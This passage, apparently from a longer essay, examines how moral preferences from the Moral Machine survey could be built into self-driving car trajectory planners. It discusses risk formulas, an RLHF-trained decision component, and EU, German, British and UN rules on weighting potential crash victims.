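Defenders of the filter can appeal to the public's own views. In Bigman and Gray's survey with the more neutral wording, large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. The filter could enforce this widely accepted principle over people's forced choices. This is a good answer for these three features, and it makes the filter less of an imposition by experts. But it assumes that people's views on policy should override their choices in single cases. If the survey had shown a majority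 for saving men first, few defenders would have programmed cars to do that, which means they are also relying on a moral standard of their own.

They can admit this, since Keeling's moral theories also need a standard from somewhere, and reflective equilibrium has never required that the standard come from survey data. But by answering this way, they give up the original conclusion. The car would now follow a rule that people had reasoned about and were prepared to defend, and the model's output would be one of the things they had considered.

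## Can such a model be built into a self-driving car, technically and legally?

Any rule people agree on for driving dilemmas has to run inside the trajectory planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed many times a second. The planner never receives a question like those on the Moral Machine.

### From two pictures to hundreds of paths

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that is meant to distribute risk fairly among road users. Its inputs are the car's position and speed, the other road users its sensors have detected, and a prediction of where each of them will go. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell curve of probability around it. The planner returns a single trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at every point. The car follows this trajectory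 for one time step, and then the planner calculates a new one.

To find that trajectory, the planner generates many candidates. Seven sideways positions, eight speeds and five durations, for example, would give 280. It then calculates a risk for every road user under every candidate:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision with that road user and H is the harm the collision would do, from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). Harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes someone's speed:

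Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

The masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, are m and v, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A logistic curve, the same shape as the choice rule, turns this change in speed and the area of impact into a probability of serious injury, which serves as H. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

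Their planner does not rank death against lifelong injury. The researchers also deliberately left out age, sex and quality of life. Occupation would be hard to include because a camera can't identify a pedestrian as a doctor.

| | Moral Machine question | This trajectory planner |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Two | Many candidates, replaced at every time step |
| Outcome for each person | Certain death or certain survival | A probability of collision and an estimated injury |
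| Age, sex, occupation | Shown in the picture | Not used |
| Time to decide | No deadline | A fraction of a second |

These differences can change the answer to a dilemma. The opening example is a tie, with three deaths either way, but a planner would estimate injuries. The passengers have seat belts, airbags and a crumple zone, so, to use invented numbers, it might put their harm at 0.2 each if the car hits the barrier and the pedestrians' harm at 0.7 each if it hits them. If a collision is certain either way, the total risk is 0.6 for swerving and 2.1 for keeping course, so the options are no longer tied, even though the planner has no information about anyone's age.

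### A small chance of severe harm or a larger chance of slight harm?

In real cases, a collision is rarely certain. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 2% chance that it hits her, with a harm of 0.8. If it brakes hard, it won't hit her, but two scooter riders are following closely, and each has a 10% chance of running into the back of the car, with a harm of 0.1. We leave out the car's passengers to keep the calculation short.

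| | Keep speed | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0 |
| Risk to each scooter rider | 0 | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.010 |
| Total risk | 0.016 | 0.020 |

Keeping speed has the lower total, but it puts all the risk on one person. Geisslinger and colleagues think that no single principle is enough for such choices, and they combine several. The Bayes principle minimises the average risk over all n road users:

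J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n

The equality principle minimises J_E, the average difference in risk between every pair of road users. The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however improbable it is:

J_M = (largest H)^γ

This term leaves out probability, so the exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks it to compensate. With γ at 1, the costs in our case are as follows.

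| Principle | Keep speed | Brake hard | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.0053 | 0.0067 | Keep speed |
| Equality | 0.0107 | 0.0067 | Brake hard |
| Maximin | 0.8 | 0.1 | Brake hard |

If all three have equal weight, the car brakes, mostly because the maximin term is far larger than the others. The Bayes principle would need more than 500 times the weight of each of the others to make the car keep its speed. If we raise γ to 20, the maximin term for keeping speed falls from 0.8 to about 0.01, and a Bayes weight 12 times each of the others is enough. The exponent γ can therefore affect the car's choice as much as the openly moral weights do, even though it looks like a technical setting.

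Answers from the Moral Machine don't help much in choosing these numbers. A respondent who saves two people instead of one is choosing between outcomes in which death is certain, so her answer doesn't show how she would trade a small chance of severe injury against a larger chance of a slight one. We can't simply multiply her utilities by the probabilities either, since that method made the wrong prediction in de Melo and colleagues' experiments on risk.

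### Limits, responsibility and simulated crashes

The rest of the planner deals with how much risk is tolerable and who created it. Geisslinger and colleagues sort the candidates into four levels of validity, and the planner always picks from the highest level available. A candidate that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level. For example, the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would be too dangerous. The maximum can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move.

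Among valid candidates, the planner minimises the sum of three penalties, for risk, discomfort and slow travel. If no valid candidate exists, it minimises only risk. A driving dilemma is a case of the second kind, so the planner handles it with the same risk formula it uses in everyday driving.

The risk cost also includes responsibility:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

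Each w is the weight of a principle, and r is a road user's responsibility for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1. Responsibility can come from breaking a traffic rule, from driving something heavy and fast, or from having been able to avoid the collision, as when a driver runs into the car in front. To identify rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area each road user could legally reach. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user may be partly responsible.

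This is the planner's nearest equivalent to the moral weight for crossing on red. A pedestrian with an r of 0.5 should have half her risk discounted from the average. As printed, however, the formula divides her risk by the number of road users, n, in J_B but not in J_R. With three road users, her risk therefore counts as 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and this part of the cost falls as the danger to her rises. Geisslinger and colleagues presumably meant to divide J_R by n as well, since they say that their planner should never try to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit. They also admit that responsibility is more complicated than any such number, since a pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because somebody is chasing him.

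The researchers compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. One was a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and the other was a standard planner that did not calculate risk. Because most risks were close to zero, the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that calculated risk reduced it for everybody compared with the standard one. The car faced about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars because collisions hurt them more.

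The injuries in the simulated crashes were weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes. They also left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The results show that a planner can shift calculated risk away from pedestrians with little added risk to its passengers, but not how many injuries this would prevent on a real street.

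Later work keeps the same general approach. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the Bayes, equality and maximin costs to train a system by trial and error. The researchers compare an "ethical" mode, which counts the risk to everyone in traffic, with a "selfish" one. They treat all road users equally but note that a designer could give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can switch between minimising the car's own risk, another road user's risk or everyone's together. The collective setting reduces total risk most, but the risk to the car itself is slightly higher.

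These planners can run without a survey, but someone has to set their parameters. Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight only as an example. They want society to agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and they plan user studies to find out what people prefer. A model like Kim and colleagues' could estimate such weights from people's choices between distributions of risk, using total risk, inequality and worst harm as features instead of children, doctors and dogs.

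### What did two raters teach the Ethical Decision Head?

Another approach is to let a system learn what is right from people's judgements instead of writing down principles for it. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a component that would take over when braking can't prevent a collision. It would choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

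They trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two actions and pick the more ethical one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each action a score that fits these choices, using the logistic choice rule with scores in place of utilities. Unlike Kim and colleagues' model, it has no separate weights for each person and no group norm, so all raters' choices train a single scoring function. A second network, the policy, then learns by trial and error to choose actions with a high reward. In the main experiment, the learned score made up 70% of that reward and fixed safety constraints the other 30%.

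Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction. The policy makes one decision per scenario and does not drive a car, even in simulation. To score the decisions, they wrote a codebook with two sets of correct answers. The "utilitarian" answer is whichever action hits the fewest pedestrians, which was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The "Kantian" answer is always to stay on course.

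The system reliably learned the Kantian answer, but as the researchers acknowledge, this shows only that the training software worked. A program that ignored the scenario would do equally well. On the utilitarian answers, the system trained with human feedback scored 17 out of 40 (42.5%) in testing. A program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the 200 scenarios, but the trained system never swerved left. In about half the scenarios, it sacrificed the car's occupants instead of minimising casualties. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and rewarded the policy directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

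The article concludes that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the system learned this preference faithfully. Its abstract goes further, contrasting ethics as philosophers define it with ethics "as humans live it". But the feedback came from only two raters, recruited from a college population, who had never studied the two ethical theories.

Two people can't show what humans in general prefer. Even if only 30% of the public favoured self-sacrifice, two people picked at random would both favour it 9% of the time. If both raters favoured it, that result would be statistically compatible with any share of the public from about 16% to 100%. Another thousand comparisons by the same raters would only add information about those two people. Mbrice and colleagues accept this in their discussion of limitations, where they describe the result as a finding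 about this particular pair.

It is also uncertain whether the system learned even this pair's preferences correctly. A dislike of swerving would not explain why it stopped swerving left but still swerved right. According to one of the article's own captions, the reward model overfitted to "human preference noise", which contradicts the claim that it learned faithfully. The 42.5% figure can't show whether it learned the pair's preferences, because it measures agreement with the codebook. A better test, like the one Kim and colleagues used, would be to leave some of the raters' choices out of training and check whether the reward model predicts them.

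The 90.3% and 42.5% figures also may not measure the same thing. The 90.3% is the highest point of a training curve, and it can't be a share of 40, 160 or 200 scenarios, since none of these gives a whole number of correct answers.

The experiment shows that the source of the reward matters a great deal. The same kind of network came close to the casualty-minimising rule when the reward encoded it, but lost the rule when most of the reward came from two people's choices. An engineer who wants a car to follow a stated principle should therefore not expect it to learn that principle from human feedback. Following people's preferences instead would require many more people and a way to check what the reward model has learned. A regulator can at least read the weights in a planner with stated principles.

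The researchers also wrote an optional penalty, switched off by default, for swerving into a pedestrian, which they justify by Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. But hitting a pedestrian while avoiding others is usually a side effect rather than a means under the removal test for intention. The penalty would forbid redirecting harm at all, which is much stricter than Kant's rule.

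### Do dilemmas matter on ordinary roads?

De Freitas and colleagues doubt that such dilemmas are of much use to engineers or regulators. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), they argue for testing a car's common sense in more realistic driving situations, as part of testing whether it can follow the rules of the road. People usually presume that a human who passes a driving test will behave sensibly in situations the test did not cover, but they don't yet presume this of a self-driving car, so its common sense has to be demonstrated.

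There are good practical reasons to focus more on anticipating hazards than on resolving dilemmas. A car that slows down near a parked van will face fewer emergencies than one that anticipates hazards poorly, even if the second car has an excellent rule for emergencies. Such a rule also depends on the car having recognised everyone correctly and still being able to steer precisely, which is least likely when something has gone badly wrong.

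But competence doesn't determine how a car distributes the remaining risk. When a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving more room makes the cyclist safer but may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. If a slightly narrower gap adds a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting the cyclist, a fleet that overtakes a billion times would hit about 100 more cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that planning in general affects who bears the risk, whether or not the programmers intended it to. A test of overall safety would rate two fleets equally if they injured the same number of people in a year, even if one injured mostly cyclists and the other mostly its own passengers.

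According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 treated dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management, in which every option is very risky. On this view, dilemmas are rare and should follow the same principles as overtaking. This only partly answers De Freitas and colleagues. It gives a reason to think about how cars distribute risk, but not to study the choice between a doctor and a homeless person, which never comes up when a car overtakes a cyclist. If regulators have limited time, they should test ordinary driving first, provided that the tests record who gets hurt as well as how many.

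### Which moral weights does the law exclude?

Some of the weights in these models would be illegal in a car in Germany. In 2017, a German government ethics commission on automated driving proposed a strict ban on distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also rejected offsetting victims against one another, though it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that the people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics binding.

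The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, contain almost the same ban. When every option endangers human life, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The rules also forbid prioritising the protection of people inside the car over that of people outside it. Human life has the highest priority, and the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take into account how vulnerable road users are.

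*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left all of these clauses unchanged. Under the existing scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. The amendment makes unlimited registrations possible only for cars that park themselves.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Its aims are for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which ran until 9 September, set out ten draft safety principles that would guide the transport secretary's decision on whether a car may drive itself on public roads. Under the sixth, cars should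 minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Under the seventh, they should take particular care around those most at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people.

This is how the EU rules and the British draft would affect the main preferences found on the Moral Machine.

| Moral weight | EU rules | British draft principles |
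|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, fitness, social status | Excluded | No explicit ban |
| Passengers over pedestrians | Excluded | Hard to reconcile with the sixth and seventh principles |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Not excluded | Not excluded, if the extra risk to passengers is not disproportionate |
| More lives over fewer | Not excluded | Fits the aim of minimising harm |
| Humans over pets | Required, since human life has priority | Not mentioned |
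| Legal over illegal crossing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Staying on course | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The respondent whose probability of swerving in the opening dilemma was 0.13 gave a weight of 0.4 to being young, −0.2 to being old and −0.3 to crossing on red. Applying the EU's ban removes her two weights for age, which shrinks the difference in utility from −1.9 to −0.9 and raises the probability of swerving to 0.29. Keeping course still has the higher utility, but only because the pedestrians are crossing on red. If a regulator excluded that too, the two options would be equal, and the law would not specify which to choose. The German commission's rule against offsetting victims likewise limits the reasons a car may use without supplying a decision.

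The ban on personal characteristics can also conflict with the instruction to consider vulnerability. The same collision is more likely to kill a frail old man than a healthy young one. A harm model that included age would be more accurate and would make a car protect old people more, the opposite of what most Moral Machine respondents wanted. It isn't clear whether using age this way would count as forbidden weighting or as proper regard for vulnerability. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid the problem by distinguishing only between people inside and outside vehicles. The British draft mentions age, but being considerate around children mostly means slowing down near them, which a car can do without ranking a child above an adult.

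The United Nations regulation on automated driving is more general. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft and gives the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than one-fifth of them object, probably no earlier than the end of January 2027. The United States is considering a parallel set of rules, and its road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), has asked for public comments on them.

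The UN regulation requires a car to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and free of unreasonable risk. These general standards rule out a moral weight only if it makes the car less safe than such a driver. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, continued monitoring, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe). For a meeting in September 2026, the forum's experts were still revising the guidance on interpreting these requirements.

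A safety case could make moral weights easier to inspect. If a planner has a weight for passengers, the manufacturer can state it and an inspector can check it. An inspector would find it much harder to establish that a reward model trained on people's choices gives no weight to age, because no single number in the network stands for age. The British government received suggestions that self-driving cars should make decisions transparently and on the basis of risk. Its draft has no separate principle for this and would leave explainability to other parts of the regulations. A minister told Parliament's Transport Committee that the full regulatory framework is expected by late 2027 (*Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*, 2026).

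### What do operators report?

*Automated vehicles* cites research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, on crashes over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, with the same reduction for motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo carried out the first study and supplied the data for the second, and the British government warns that the findings may not hold for other companies or in Britain.

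The government also mentions an operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver", who never gets tired or distracted. The ideal driver is a standard of competence, like those in the British Act and the UN regulation. A company can meet it without stating how its cars weigh a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's.

Waymo's figures give some evidence about how its cars distribute risk, because they are broken down by type of road user. If the cars had protected passengers by endangering people outside, injuries to pedestrians and cyclists should not have fallen so far. But the figures don't show how the planner chooses when it has to put somebody at risk. A company's cars could have low injury rates for every group and still give passengers slightly more weight than the law allows, because the totals depend far more on avoiding most crashes than on how the cars handle the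 few that remain. To check, a regulator would have to inspect the planner's cost function, or test the planner in simulations that vary the danger to passengers and pedestrians and see when it changes course.
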